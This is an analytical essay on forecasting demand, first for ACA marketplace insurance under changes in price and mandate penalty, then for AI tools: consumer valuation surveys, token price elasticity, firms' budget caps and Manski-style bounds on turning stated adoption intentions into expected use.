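Enrolment fell by a third even though the plan was free both before and after, so a forecast based only on price would have predicted no change. The premium results suggest that a price rise of roughly $50 a month would have caused a similar fall. The comparison is loose because the people in the two studies had different incomes, but it gives an idea of how much a small task can matter to someone who is nearly indifferent.

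Low take-up at a good price also occurs outside American health insurance. *Barriers to Household Risk Management* (Cole, Giné and colleagues, 2013) reports randomised trials in rural India of insurance that paid out when rainfall was poor. Households were sensitive to price, but take-up would not have become widespread even if the policy had returned as large a share of premiums in claims as American insurance does. The evidence suggested that households also didn't fully trust the product, were short of cash when they had to pay, or didn't have the risk in mind. A forecaster who attributed low sales to price alone would have overestimated the effect of a discount.

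### Removing the penalty

If forecasters overestimate how strongly people respond to a cost, they should also overestimate the effect of removing it. The mandate penalty allows a check, because Congress reduced it to zero from 2019. In November 2017, CBO estimated that ending the mandate would leave 4 million more people uninsured in 2019 and 13 million more in 2027.

Average marketplace enrolment was 9.9 million in 2018, 9.8 million in 2019 and 10.4 million in 2020. BenefitsPRO's *CMS* (2020) reports that enrolment across the whole individual market, which includes plans bought directly from insurers, fell 3% between 2018 and 2019. That market peaked at 14.5 million customers in 2016, so the fall was less than half a million.

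CBO's 4 million also included people giving up Medicaid and employer plans, which these counts leave out, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, enrolment changed very little in the individual market, where the penalty should have mattered most. This fits the earlier shortfall, because a model that overstates the penalty's effect will predict too many customers when the penalty begins and too many departures when it ends.

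### Cutting the price, then raising it

Congress made the tax credits more generous from 2021 by lowering the maximum contribution and extending the credits to people above 400% of the poverty level, capping what they paid for a benchmark plan at 8.5% of income. Average enrolment had stayed near 10 million for five years, then rose to 11.7 million in 2021. It reached 22.3 million over the first seven months of 2025, according to KFF's *What We Know So Far About 2026 ACA Marketplace Enrollment* (2026).

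In March 2015, CBO projected that 22 million people would be enrolled in 2025. Enrolment reached that level, but only after Congress made the insurance much cheaper by increasing the credits. CBO had assumed the original credits, so the match makes its forecast look more accurate than it was.

Free plans seem to have been especially attractive. According to a summary by HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff, a report by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) found that enrolment grew by 12.9 million between 2021 and 2025. People with incomes between 100% and 150% of the poverty level, who had become eligible for silver plans with no premium, accounted for 59% of that growth.

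The extra credits expired at the end of 2025. In its December 2024 letter, CBO estimated that their expiry would leave 2.2 million more people uninsured in 2026 than an extension would, and 3.7 million more in 2027. It expected a delayed response because many plans renew automatically. CBO had also projected average marketplace enrolment of 16.9 million in 2026.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
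|---|---|---|---|
| Paid marketplace enrolment, February | 21.8 million | 19.2 million | −12% |
| Whole individual market, June | 25.2 million | 20.5 million | −18% |
| Average marketplace enrolment: KFF's May estimate for 2026 | 22.3 million | 17.5 million | −22% |
| Average marketplace enrolment: CBO's projection for 2026 | 22.3 million | 16.9 million | −24% |

The February figures are from KFF's *How Has ACA Marketplace Enrollment Changed Across States in 2026?* (2026) and the June figures are from KFF's *Individual Market Enrollment Continues to Fall Through Mid-2026* (2026). Initial sign-ups had fallen by only 5%. The decline grew as bills arrived and people stopped paying, much as CBO expected. In Louisiana, sign-ups rose by about 1% but paid enrolment fell by 27%.

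Many customers stayed but chose cheaper plans. KFF had estimated that subsidised customers would pay 114% more on average if everyone kept the same plan. The average payment across all customers rose by 58%, from $113 to $178 a month. The rise was smaller partly because those facing the steepest increases left and partly because others switched to "bronze" plans, which have low premiums and high deductibles (the amount a patient pays before the insurer starts to). The bronze share of sign-ups rose from 30% to 40%.

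Some of these switches look costly. A person at 150% of the poverty level could have kept a silver plan with a deductible of about $80 by paying around $82 a month. In states using the federal website, the share of eligible people who chose such reduced-deductible plans fell from 66% to 45%.

The $65 monthly rise gives a rough test of whether price responses in one place apply elsewhere. At the Massachusetts rate, with a quarter of enrollees lost for each $39 a month, enrolment should have fallen by nearly 40%. Finkelstein and colleagues also cite Pietro Tebaldi's estimate for California's marketplace, that enrolment falls 2% to 4% for each $100 a year. That implies a fall of about 15% to 27%, much closer to the 2026 figures. The test is only rough because the average rise combines very different increases for different people, but a forecaster who applied the Massachusetts rate to the whole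 country would have greatly overstated the loss.

### Was it the price?

*Obamacare Enrollment Falls by Nearly 3 Million in One Year* (Stonehill, 2026) reports that the Trump administration's health department, HHS, instead attributes the 2026 fall to its crackdown on improper and fraudulent enrolment. HHS estimates that there were 5.6 million improper enrolments in 2025 and 2.6 million in 2026. Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, accepts the department's conclusion that this reduction explains the entire net decline.

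On the HHS figures, total enrolment fell from 22.1 million in 2025 to 19.2 million in 2026, while proper enrolment would have risen slightly, from 16.5 million to 16.6 million. This would mean that genuine customers hardly responded to a large price rise, which is difficult to believe given who left. People with incomes between 400% and 500% of the poverty level lost their credits completely, and their sign-ups fell by 44%. They made up 3% of sign-ups in 2025 but accounted for 27% of the drop in sign-ups.

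New Mexico replaced the lost federal money in full and was the only state where paid enrolment rose, by 14%. The Commonwealth Fund found that middle-income customers in California who had lost their credits cancelled at twice the previous year's rate, while the poorest, whom state subsidies protected, were less likely to cancel than before.

Improper enrolment probably explains some of the decline, but among people on low incomes it is hard to distinguish from weak demand. Someone whom a broker signed up for a free plan without their knowledge won't pay when a bill arrives, and neither will someone who knew about the plan but thought it was barely worth having. Both appear in the enrolment data as people who dropped out when the price rose above zero. The 2025 total was therefore a poor guide to how many people wanted insurance enough to pay even a little for it.

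If KFF's estimate of 17.5 million is about right, CBO's projection for 2026 will have missed by less than a million, compared with 11 million for 2016. CBO probably came closer because it had better data. In 2010 it was predicting how people and employers would respond to a market that did not yet exist. By 2024 it had ten years of enrolment data, including the response to a large price cut, and was predicting how existing customers would respond when that cut ended.

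## Estimating how sensitive AI demand is to price

When the price of AI falls, people and firms that don't use it may start, and those that already do may use more. Forecasts often combine these effects by applying a single price elasticity to total use. That may be good enough for predicting next year's chatbot queries, but it can badly overstate the number of new adopters if most of the extra use comes from existing customers.

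Unlike CBO, AI forecasters have no long record of how people responded to known prices. They have surveys of how much people value the tools, bank records of who pays, and usage logs from firms that buy AI by the token (usually a short word or part of a longer one). Nearly all of this evidence is about people and firms that already use AI.

### What consumers say the tools are worth

Most consumers pay nothing for AI, so sales figures can't show how much they value it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, instead asked each respondent one yes-or-no question, which was whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude for a month, starting the next day, in exchange for a sum of money. The sum was chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. The offer was hypothetical, so nobody received any money or lost access.

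A single yes or no shows only whether a person's valuation is above or below the sum offered. But because the researchers offered random sums, they could fit a curve to the share of people who refused each amount. The median valuation is the amount that half of users would refuse. The mean is the area under the curve, which the researchers cut off at $500.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
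| Respondents | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Mean valuation, per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median valuation, per month | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| US users aged 18–64 | 99 million | 115 million |
| Total value to users, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The 2025 median is uncertain because the paper also gives it as $2.27, but both figures are very small. In an earlier survey of 502 people in late 2024, the median was $0.52.

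The mean is about eleven times the median in 2026 because a minority of users value the tools very highly. The published mean and median, together with the formula that the researchers fitted, are enough to reconstruct the March 2026 curve approximately:

| Offer for a month without AI | Share of users who would refuse |
|---|---|
| $1 | 73% |
| $5 | 58% |
| $20 | 44% |
| $100 | 29% |
| $500 | 18% |

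More than a quarter of users would give up every chatbot for a month in exchange for $1, while 29% would turn down $100. About 70% of the mean valuation comes from the part of the demand curve above $100. A forecaster who saw only the mean might expect almost every user to pay $20 a month, but most users say the tools are worth less than that to them.

In the threshold model, the typical user is close to ambivalent even at a price of zero. A hassle as unwelcome as a $5 monthly fee, such as a tedious login or a long wait for answers, would put off about 42% of users, though heavy users would barely notice it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that frequency of use was the strongest predictor of a person's valuation. The median valuation was about $37 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent ones.

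The top of the curve is the least certain part. The paper reports that 12% of respondents refused $500, but the reconstructed curve implies 18%, so the fitted mean may be too high. The cut-off at $500 lowers the mean, because it counts someone who would want $5,000 as wanting $500. Neither problem affects the median much, which is another reason to prefer it when judging how many people will adopt.

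The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's web page *What is generative AI worth?* reports a third survey, from July 2026, that put the total value at $183 billion a year. That is 58% more than a year earlier but only about 6% more than in March. Between March and July, the number of users grew while the average valuation fell slightly. We would expect this if the newest users have the least to gain, even if nobody values the tools less than before. But each survey drew a new sample, so the small fall may be noise.

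These surveys are useful for comparing groups of users or different years, since any bias from hypothetical questions is probably similar each time. They are a poor guide to what people would actually pay. People generally want more money to give something up than they would spend to get it, so $11.40 is probably too high an estimate of what the typical user would pay for access.

The surveys also can't show whether non-users would start using generative AI, because the researchers screened out anyone who had never used it. That group was still large. Parks Associates, a market research firm, found in the second quarter of 2026 that 63% of consumers in US households with internet access used generative AI and another 17% knew about it but didn't use it. Price is unlikely to be what keeps non-users away, since the best-known chatbots have free versions, and a price cut can't bring in many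 people who have already turned those down.

### Who pays for a subscription

The reconstructed curve suggests that at most 44% of users would stay if AI companies withdrew their free versions and charged everyone $20 a month. Far fewer people pay while free versions are available. Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026) found that about 3% of the bank's customer households were paying for AI services in early 2026, and that their median spending was $20 a month. About 60% of paying households spent $20 or less, and 7% spent more than $100. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reports a similar share, about 2%, from PNC Bank.

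The survey respondents could have been honest despite the gap between 44% and 3%. As with insurance, the value of paid AI depends on the alternative, and for many people the free version is nearly as good. Kirby Plessas, a technology enthusiast interviewed by Michigan Public (2026), spends $40 a month on two AI subscriptions and still thinks free AI is good enough for most people.

Other surveys find that a much larger share of people pay. Parks Associates found that 22% of consumers in households with internet access used a paid version, up from 15% in late 2024. Some of these users have access through an employer, and Bank of America leaves out corporate cards. The bank also identifies AI payments by company name, so it may miss subscriptions bought through an app store or in a bundle. The 2–3% figure is the better starting point for forecasting household spending, though it may be too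 low. The 22% figure is better for forecasting how many people use the more capable versions.

These shares also help in judging a forecast of consumer revenue. The bank's analysts expect that the US market for AI services could reach $75 billion a year. That would be $54 a month for each of the 115 million users in the Stanford estimate. If 44% of those users paid $20 a month, revenue would be only about $12 billion a year. To reach $75 billion, AI companies would need some combination of many more users, much more expensive plans and income from other sources.

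### What the 2026 price changes can show

Consumer prices moved in both directions in 2026. Google cut its cheapest US plan from $7.99 to $4.99 a month and its most expensive from $250 to $200 (PYMNTS, *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers*). In September, OpenAI announced a new $500 plan and said it would halve the usage included in its $200 plan from 30 October (Constantin, 2026, *'A new renaissance of creativity'*). A customer who had been using the whole allowance would then pay twice as much per unit of use.

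Offering both a cheap plan and an expensive one suits a market where the mean valuation of AI is far above the median. The cheap plan might attract some of the many people who think AI is worth a few dollars a month, and the expensive one brings in more revenue from the few who think it is worth hundreds.

The price cuts don't yet provide a good estimate of consumer price elasticity, because paid use was already growing quickly before them and the models were improving at the same time. In PNC's data, the share of households paying for AI rose roughly 155% in a year. *Consumers subscribe to more spending* (Bank of America Institute, 2026) reports that Generation Z customers' spending on the category that includes AI, newspapers and audiobooks rose 61% in a year. If subscriptions to Google's cheapest plan doubled after its price was cut, a forecaster still wouldn't know how many of the new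 customers would have signed up anyway. A trial that offered different prices to randomly chosen people would be much more convincing.

### A price elasticity for firms

The evidence is better for firms that buy AI by the token. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of AI models through one connection. To estimate price elasticity, they had to separate the effects of price and quality, because better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular.

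They solved this by looking at open-source models, which many companies can host and sell at different prices. If one host lowers its price for a model and the others don't, the model hasn't changed, so a shift in usage towards that host is probably a response to price. The researchers compared how many tokens each host processed for each model each day, across 32,539 observations. They controlled for the host's speed, lasting differences between hosts, and days when a model became more popular everywhere.

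The estimated elasticity was −1.11, meaning a 1% lower price was associated with about 1.1% more tokens. The standard error was 0.22, so the data are consistent with elasticities from about −0.7 to −1.5. Without the controls for model quality, the estimate was −0.55.

When elasticity is near −1, a price cut barely changes total spending. Suppose a firm buys 100 million tokens at $1 per million and the price falls by 20%. At an elasticity of −1.11, it buys about 128 million tokens at $0.80 per million, and its bill rises from $100 to about $102.50.

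The next table repeats the calculation for a larger price cut and for other elasticities. Both sizes of cut are realistic. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its smaller models, by 80% to $0.20 per million input tokens (TechSpot, *OpenAI reaches one billion active users as it cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026), and the price of the larger Terra model by 20% (iClarified, *OpenAI Cuts GPT-5.6 Luna Pricing by 80%, Terra by 20%*, 2026).

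| Elasticity | 20% cut: tokens | 20% cut: spending | 80% cut: tokens | 80% cut: spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +12% | −11% | 2.2 times | −55% |
| −1.0 | +25% | no change | 5 times | no change |
| −1.11 | +28% | +2.5% | 6 times | +19% |

The choice of elasticity matters little for a small price cut, but for an 80% cut it determines whether forecast spending halves or rises. Forecasters should be especially wary of applying an elasticity estimated from small daily price changes to a cut that large.

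Demand across the whole market is probably less sensitive to price than an elasticity of −1.11 implies. When a host cuts its price, some of its extra tokens come from customers who switch from other hosts, which doesn't add to total demand. OpenRouter also automatically chooses the host for many requests, partly based on price, so some of the measured response doesn't reflect customers' decisions. Demirer and colleagues conclude that price cuts are unlikely to raise total spending in the short run.

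Demand may respond differently to price in the long run, because firms take time to decide what to use AI for. PYMNTS reports that per-token prices have fallen about 98% since 2022, while companies' AI bills have risen by an estimated 320%. If price were the only cause, the elasticity would be about −1.4. But models also became far more capable, and firms began to use agents, which carry out a task in many steps and use many more tokens. PYMNTS also reports that an interaction that cost about $0.04 in 2023 costs around $1.20 on an agentic system. The −1.4 estimate includes the response to better products, so a forecast that applied it to a price cut with no improvement in quality would be too high.

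None of this shows whether a firm without AI would adopt it at a lower price. The OpenRouter data covers only users who had already signed up, connected the service to their software and found a use for it.

### Firms that cap their token bills

As AI bills grew in 2026, some firms started to limit them, but this doesn't necessarily mean that AI adoption is about to stall. Kelly (2026), in *‘AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise’*, reports that 89% of organizations had scaled back or redesigned their AI plans that year because of token costs. The figure comes from Cloudera, which sells data and AI software. It counts firms that redesigned their plans along with firms that scaled back, and a firm can redesign its plans without using less AI, for example by moving routine work to a cheaper model.

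EY (2026), a consultancy that sells advice on AI, commissioned a survey of 534 senior US business leaders in April and May. Among those whose organizations were investing in AI and paying for tokens, 98% said the costs had made them reconsider their approach. But reconsidering didn't usually mean cutting back:

- 37% said that they were reconsidering the scope of their AI rollout by expanding it, and 15% were considering a reduction.
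- 29% were speeding up the rollout, and 15% were slowing it down.

Both surveys come from companies that sell to firms worried about AI costs, so the concern may be overstated. The EY answers are still informative because respondents who said they were worried about costs were more likely to be expanding than cutting back.

Individual cases suggest that the worry is real among heavy users. PYMNTS reports that Uber used up its AI coding budget well ahead of schedule and that Microsoft withdrew some AI coding licences a few months after issuing them. The head of the FinOps Foundation, an association for people who manage technology spending, said that in April he began hearing from companies that had already spent three times their AI budget for the year. Reuters' *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend* (2026) reports that OpenAI's July price cuts came as customers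 were becoming warier of costs.

If a firm has a fixed token budget, its demand has a price elasticity of exactly −1. For example, if it spends $1 million a year on tokens whatever the price, a 20% price cut buys it 25% more tokens and its spending doesn't change. The more firms set fixed budgets, the closer the elasticity of demand from existing customers will be to −1.

Caps affect how much companies use AI but hardly change how many use it. A company that limits each programmer to $500 of tokens a month is still using AI, and every survey in the second section would count it. Spending forecasts are more vulnerable, because AI spending among Ramp's customers is so concentrated that decisions by a few heavy users could make a forecast too high even while adoption kept rising.

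### Why other firms don't use AI

The extra questions that the Census Bureau attached to the BTOS asked non-adopters directly why they did not plan to use AI during the next six months. Firms could give more than one reason. Smith, in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*, reports the answers for one state, whose adoption figures are very close to the national ones:

| Reason for not planning to use AI | Share of North Carolina firms with no plans |
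|---|---|
| Not applicable to the business | 63% |
| Lack of knowledge about AI | 22% |
| Privacy or security concerns | 22% |
| Cost | 7% |
| Lack of skilled workers | 6% |

The national figure for "not applicable" was 61.6%, according to an analysis by the office-space company WeWork that appears in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*.

Few of these firms think price is what stops them, which makes sense because a small business can already use a chatbot for free. But "not applicable" is a vague answer. Some firms probably have no use for AI, others may never have looked into what it could do for them, and some respondents may have just picked a quick answer. In the questionnaire for an earlier version of the supplement, available on omb.report, "not applicable" was the first option. The survey's low response rate also means that the respondents may not be typical.

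*Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the Bulgarian chamber of commerce (BCCI), uses 2025 data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Among European firms that had considered AI but did not use it, 70% cited missing expertise, 54% cited unclear legal consequences, and only 18% said AI was not useful to them.

The surveys probably disagree mostly because they cover different firms. Eurostat's figures cover firms with at least ten employees that had considered using AI. A firm that never considered it is missing from the European data but would probably choose "not applicable" in the American survey. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* seems to include both kinds of firm, and its two most common reasons were no identified need and limited AI skills. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a euro-area survey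 in which firms that made little or no use of AI most often mentioned a lack of skills, followed by privacy, ethics and compatibility with their existing systems.

The surveys suggest that firms that haven't considered AI see no benefit in it, while those that have are put off by hassle costs. In the threshold model, these include a lack of expertise and legal uncertainty, and cheaper tokens do little to reduce either. Price does matter to some firms. Among British businesses that mentioned ethical concerns, high costs were the next most significant barrier.

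A merged elasticity can mislead, as in North Carolina, where about 19% of firms used AI. Applying the elasticity of −1.11 to that share implies that a 20% price cut would raise it to about 24%, a gain of five points. But 56% of firms had no plans to use AI, and only 7% of those, or about 4% of all firms, mentioned cost. Even if all of that 4% adopted AI, the gain would be smaller than forecast, and many of them would need a discount much larger than 20%.

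The forecaster could still be right, because the Bureau asked for reasons only from firms that said they would not be using AI in six months. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that about 21% of firms in the state, and 22% nationally, answered "don't know" instead. These undecided firms are the most likely to be marginal users, and they outnumber the firms that were already using AI. An adoption forecast depends most on how they would respond to a lower price, which none of these surveys measured.

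## Converting stated intentions into expected use

The Census Bureau also asks firms in BTOS whether they expect to use AI during the next six months. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of US firms were using AI and 22% expected to be, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Using the 22% as a forecast for six months later would be accurate only if every firm that expected to use AI did so and no other firm did, or if the errors in each direction cancelled out.

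### How a yes or no hides ambivalence

Suppose a firm is ambivalent about AI. Whether it adopts will depend on things that haven't happened yet, such as the release of a better model or a cut to its budget, so its chance of adopting may be about even. On a yes-or-no question, it has to round that chance to 100% or 0%, so a firm with a 51% chance gives the same answer as one with a 99% chance.

Even in the best case, this rounding loses a lot of information. Manski (1989), in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, a paper that he published in a journal the following year, assumed that respondents know their true chance of doing something and say yes if it is more than half. Let p be the share who say yes. The share who adopt is then

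$$p \times a_{\text{yes}} + (1-p) \times a_{\text{no}}$$

where a(yes) and a(no) are the shares of each group that go on to adopt. Everyone who says yes has at least a 50% chance, so a(yes) lies between 0.5 and 1. Everyone who says no has at most a 50% chance, so a(no) lies between 0 and 0.5. Putting in the extremes gives the bounds:

- The lowest possible adoption is 0.5p, when half of the people who say yes adopt and nobody else does.
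- The highest is p + 0.5(1 − p), or 0.5 + 0.5p, when everyone who says yes adopts and so does half of everyone else.

If 22% of firms say they intend to adopt AI, actual adoption can be anywhere from 11% to 61%. The range is 50 points wide whatever share of firms says yes. A larger sample doesn't narrow it, because the uncertainty comes from the yes-or-no question.

The range also extends further above the stated figure (39 points) than below it (11 points), because most firms said no and any of them might change their minds. If 80% had said yes, the range would run from 40% to 90%, mostly below the stated figure.

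Three hypothetical populations show how the same 22% can lead to very different outcomes.

| Population | Chance of adopting among firms that say yes | Chance among firms that say no | Share that adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all firms have decided | 95% | 5% | 25% |
| Firms that say yes are ambivalent | 60% | 5% | 17% |
| Firms that say no are ambivalent | 95% | 40% | 52% |

In a more extreme example from Manski, everyone has a 51% chance of doing something, so everyone says yes and about half do it. A forecast based on their answers would be almost twice the true figure, although nobody lied or misjudged their own chances.

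### When the bounds fail

The bounds depend on respondents knowing their chances and answering honestly. People often overstate what they would do or pay when their answer has no consequences, which economists call hypothetical bias. If firms say yes whenever they have at least a 30% chance of adopting, and 22% say yes, the lower bound on adoption drops from 11% to 6.6%.

Manski tested the bounds on a survey of Americans who had finished high school in 1972. In autumn 1973, the respondents answered questions about what they expected to be doing in October 1974, and a year later they reported what they were doing. These are the results for men:

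| Activity | Expected to do it | Did it | Did it, of those who said yes | Did it, of those who said no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 74% | 70% | 80% | 42% |
| Academic courses | 43% | 33% | 67% | 6% |
| Vocational courses | 17% | 5% | 16% | 3% |
| Military service | 9% | 8% | 67% | 1% |
| Homemaking | 2% | 0.5% | 9% | 0.4% |

The answers about paid work, academic courses and military service fit the bounds, but those about vocational courses don't. Because 17% of men expected to take one, the bounds imply that at least 9% should have done so, but only 5% did. Manski saw no obvious event that year that would explain the shortfall, and he chose not to speculate about why the bounds failed. Hypothetical bias is one possible explanation, since saying yes to a course is much easier than enrolling.

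The bounds can also fail when one event affects everyone at once. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 40% chance of adopting. If their reasons are unrelated, about 400 will adopt. But if they are all waiting for the same court ruling, which has a 40% chance of going their way, either all 1,000 will adopt or none will. Every firm would correctly have said it did not expect to adopt, so the upper bound would be 50%, yet a favorable ruling would bring adoption to 100%. Major model releases and new laws could affect AI adoption in this way, so the bounds are less dependable for AI than for decisions that depend on personal circumstances.

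The "do not know" answers in BTOS are another complication. ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* describes a 2025 survey in which 13.7% of firms expected to use AI and nearly two-thirds did not, which leaves about a fifth undecided. In the later survey, the answers were roughly 22% yes, 22% "do not know" and 56% no. If the undecided firms could have any probability of adopting, from 0 to 100%, the upper bound on expected use rises from 61% to 72%.

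The range would be narrower if "do not know" had a fixed meaning. If every firm used it to mean a 25% to 75% chance of adopting, adoption could be anywhere from about 22% to 52%. But Manski points out that such answers are hard to interpret unless respondents agree on the cut-offs and the researcher knows what they are.

### Using realization rates

Forecasters can narrow their range of estimates by checking what people who gave similar answers in the past went on to do. Among people who said they would adopt, the share who then did is called the realization rate.

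A forecaster also needs to know how many people who said no adopted anyway. In a 1970 survey of American women, 40.5% intended to have more children, and by 1975, 34.0% of all the women surveyed had done so. Manski reports that 66% of those who intended to have more children did, as did 12% of those who didn't intend to. Multiplying 40.5% by 66% gives 27%, which is too low. Adding 12% of the other 59.5% gives the observed 34%.

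The women were much worse at predicting when they would have a child. Among those who wanted more children, 41% of those who expected the next one within two years had it by then, compared with 29% of those who didn't expect it that soon. If firms are similar, asking whether they will ever adopt AI will be more informative than asking when.

Market researchers usually ask people how likely they are to buy something, on a five-point scale from "definitely will not" to "definitely will". Morwitz (2012), in *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior*, reviews 60 years of research and concludes that the answers are correlated with purchases but predict them imperfectly. Someone who plans to replace a car may lose their job or find that the new model is delayed, and someone with no such plan may crash their old car and need another. Unplanned purchases are less common than unfulfilled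 plans, but when most people say they won't buy, even a low purchase rate among them can add many buyers.

*When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?* (Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta, 1997; final version 2007) found that intentions predict purchases better for existing products than for new ones, and better over short periods than long ones. On both counts, a firm's plan to use a chatbot six months from now should predict its actual use better than its plan to be using AI agents in 2030.

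Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar (2000), in *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services*, tested four intention-based forecasting methods on data about French cars, American cars and American wireless services. For these existing products, all four methods were more accurate than extrapolating past sales, although an earlier comparison by other researchers had found the opposite.

Realization rates from surveys may be too high for people who weren't surveyed, because asking people about their plans can make them more likely to carry them out. An article on MarketingProfs by the marketing researcher Pierre Chandon explains how to check for this. Researchers record the purchases of people who took the survey and of a matched group who didn't. They use a statistical model to estimate, from background data, what intentions people in both groups would have reported, then check whether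 those estimates predict purchases equally well in each group.

### Asking for a probability

A survey could instead ask each firm for the percentage chance that it will be using AI in six months. If the firms know their chances, the average of their answers is the expected adoption rate. In the three hypothetical populations above, the averages would be 25%, 17% and 52%, while the yes-or-no question gives 22% in all three.

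When Manski wrote his paper, survey researchers rarely asked people for probabilities because they doubted that people could answer sensibly. He wasn't sure they had evidence for this view. Economists have asked for probabilities increasingly often since the early 1990s (Manski 2004). Asking for a probability removes the rounding in yes-or-no answers, but firms can still overstate their chances of adopting AI, and one event can still change every firm's plans.

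Marketing researchers can also estimate purchase probabilities from ordinary intention questions. *Predicting Behavior from Intention-to-buy Measures* (Bemmaor, 1995) presents a model that uses these questions to calculate upper and lower bounds for the share of people who will buy. The actual shares fell within those bounds in several data sets.

Forecasters should also check whether a survey asked firms what they expect to do later or what they would choose today. Suppose a firm is waiting for a ruling on whether it may use AI with customer data. There is a 60% chance the ruling will allow it, in which case adopting AI would gain the firm $1,000, and a 40% chance it won't, in which case having adopted would cost the firm $5,000. If the firm had to choose today, adopting would lose it $1,400 on average, so it would say no. But if it can wait for the ruling, it will probably adopt, so it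 should say yes when asked what it expects to do. A survey that asks "would you adopt this now?" can therefore make future adoption look too low.

### Firms' AI expectations and their later use

*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a 2026 working paper by Highfill and Samuels from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), compares the share of firms in BTOS that expected to be using AI within six months with the share that was using it six months later. In data from 2023 to 2026, adoption was slower than firms expected at first, then briefly faster, and has recently been close to what they expected.

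The first forecasts were too high. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. The national figures in the Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023) imply a much larger expected rise, from 3.8% of firms to 6.5%. Because so few firms used AI, one extra percentage point was 26% growth, so small differences in the data can greatly change growth rates from this period.

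Firms then did better at anticipating a change. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, found that the share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024, about six months before growth in actual use sped up. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to be using AI within six months, and Allen's note for the Federal Reserve found that adoption was in line with that by the end of June.

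In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026. The expected use rate of 22% in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* was about as accurate. Use averaged 21.1% in the six surveys from mid-May to late July 2026, roughly six months after firms gave that answer, according to figures from Kent Applied. A forecast that adoption would stay at 18% would have been three points too low, so the firms' answers were useful.

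More recent expectations have been too low. A Census Bureau handout for the National Academies shows that in April 2026 about 22% of firms expected to be using AI by the autumn. In early October, 24.6% of firms were using it.

In 2025, 13.7% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, but their expectations can't be checked against actual use because the Census Bureau broadened its question before the six months were up.

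The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* found that firms' expectations were within two percentage points of actual use on average across the whole period. An error of two points is small when 20% of firms use AI, but it is half the rise that firms expected over six months in November 2025, which Goldschlag calculated was only about four points. Forecasts several years ahead depend more on expected growth than on the starting level, and firms are much less accurate about growth.

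Accuracy also varied a lot between industries. In late 2025, firms in professional, scientific and technical services and in finance and insurance underestimated how much their AI use would grow by the second quarter of 2026. Both industries already used AI more than most and expected their use to rise by only about three points, while manufacturing, wholesale trade and education expected five or six. Firms that already use AI heavily may assume they have little left to add.

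Some of the differences between industries are probably noise. Goldschlag puts the standard error of each industry's figures at about one to three points. The gap between an industry's expected rate and its later rate therefore has a standard error of roughly 1.4 to 4 points, so a miss of two or three points in one industry is weak evidence of a real difference.

Highfill and Samuels describe the overall pattern as a learning curve, in which firms get better at judging what they can use AI for. The BEA says a longer run of data is needed to confirm this. Steady growth might explain the recent match just as well, because expectations are easier to get right when nothing changes suddenly. The underestimate in autumn 2026 is also a reason for caution.

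Firms were worse at predicting what AI would do for them than whether they would use it. Highfill and Samuels compared early adopters' reasons for taking up AI in 2016–2018 with what then happened to output and productivity in their industries. In industries where firms often wanted to expand their range of goods or services, productivity later grew relatively faster. But where they wanted to automate work, there was no statistically significant relative fall in labour's contribution to growth. The industry data are coarse, so some firms may have achieved their aims without a visible effect on the figures.

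McKinsey's survey gives a similar result for jobs. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organization's workforce in the coming year. Tinkoff and colleagues found that about half that share, or roughly 16%, reported a reduction a year later, which matches Manski's lower bound for a stated 32%.

### Accurate totals and wrong individual answers

A survey can predict the total well even if many respondents are wrong about themselves. In the high-school survey, 74% of the men expected to be working a year later, and 70% were. But 20% of those who expected to be working weren't, and 42% of those who didn't expect to be working were. About one man in four predicted wrongly, but most of the errors cancelled out.

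The same may be true of AI, because Highfill and Samuels compare overall shares, not the answers of individual firms. Suppose that 220 of 1,000 firms expect to use AI and 211 later do. Two very different sets of firms could produce this total:

| | Said yes and adopted | Said no and adopted | Total adopters | Realization rate | Firms that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms know their own plans well | 205 | 6 | 211 | 93% | 21 |
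| Many firms are ambivalent | 150 | 61 | 211 | 68% | 131 |

The difference between the two cases matters to a software company forecasting sales to customers who have said they will buy, though not to a forecaster of national adoption, because the company's list leaves out the firms that said no and adopted anyway. In the second case, the company would expect 220 sales and make 150. The Census Bureau could find out which case is true by linking each firm's answer to what the same firm reported 24 weeks later.

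A total that is right because errors offset each other is also less dependable than one based on accurate answers. A small surprise changes few plans when most firms know what they will do. But if the total is right only because 70 firms dropped out and 61 others joined, a new security rule could easily stop many of the 61.

### Attitudes and decisions

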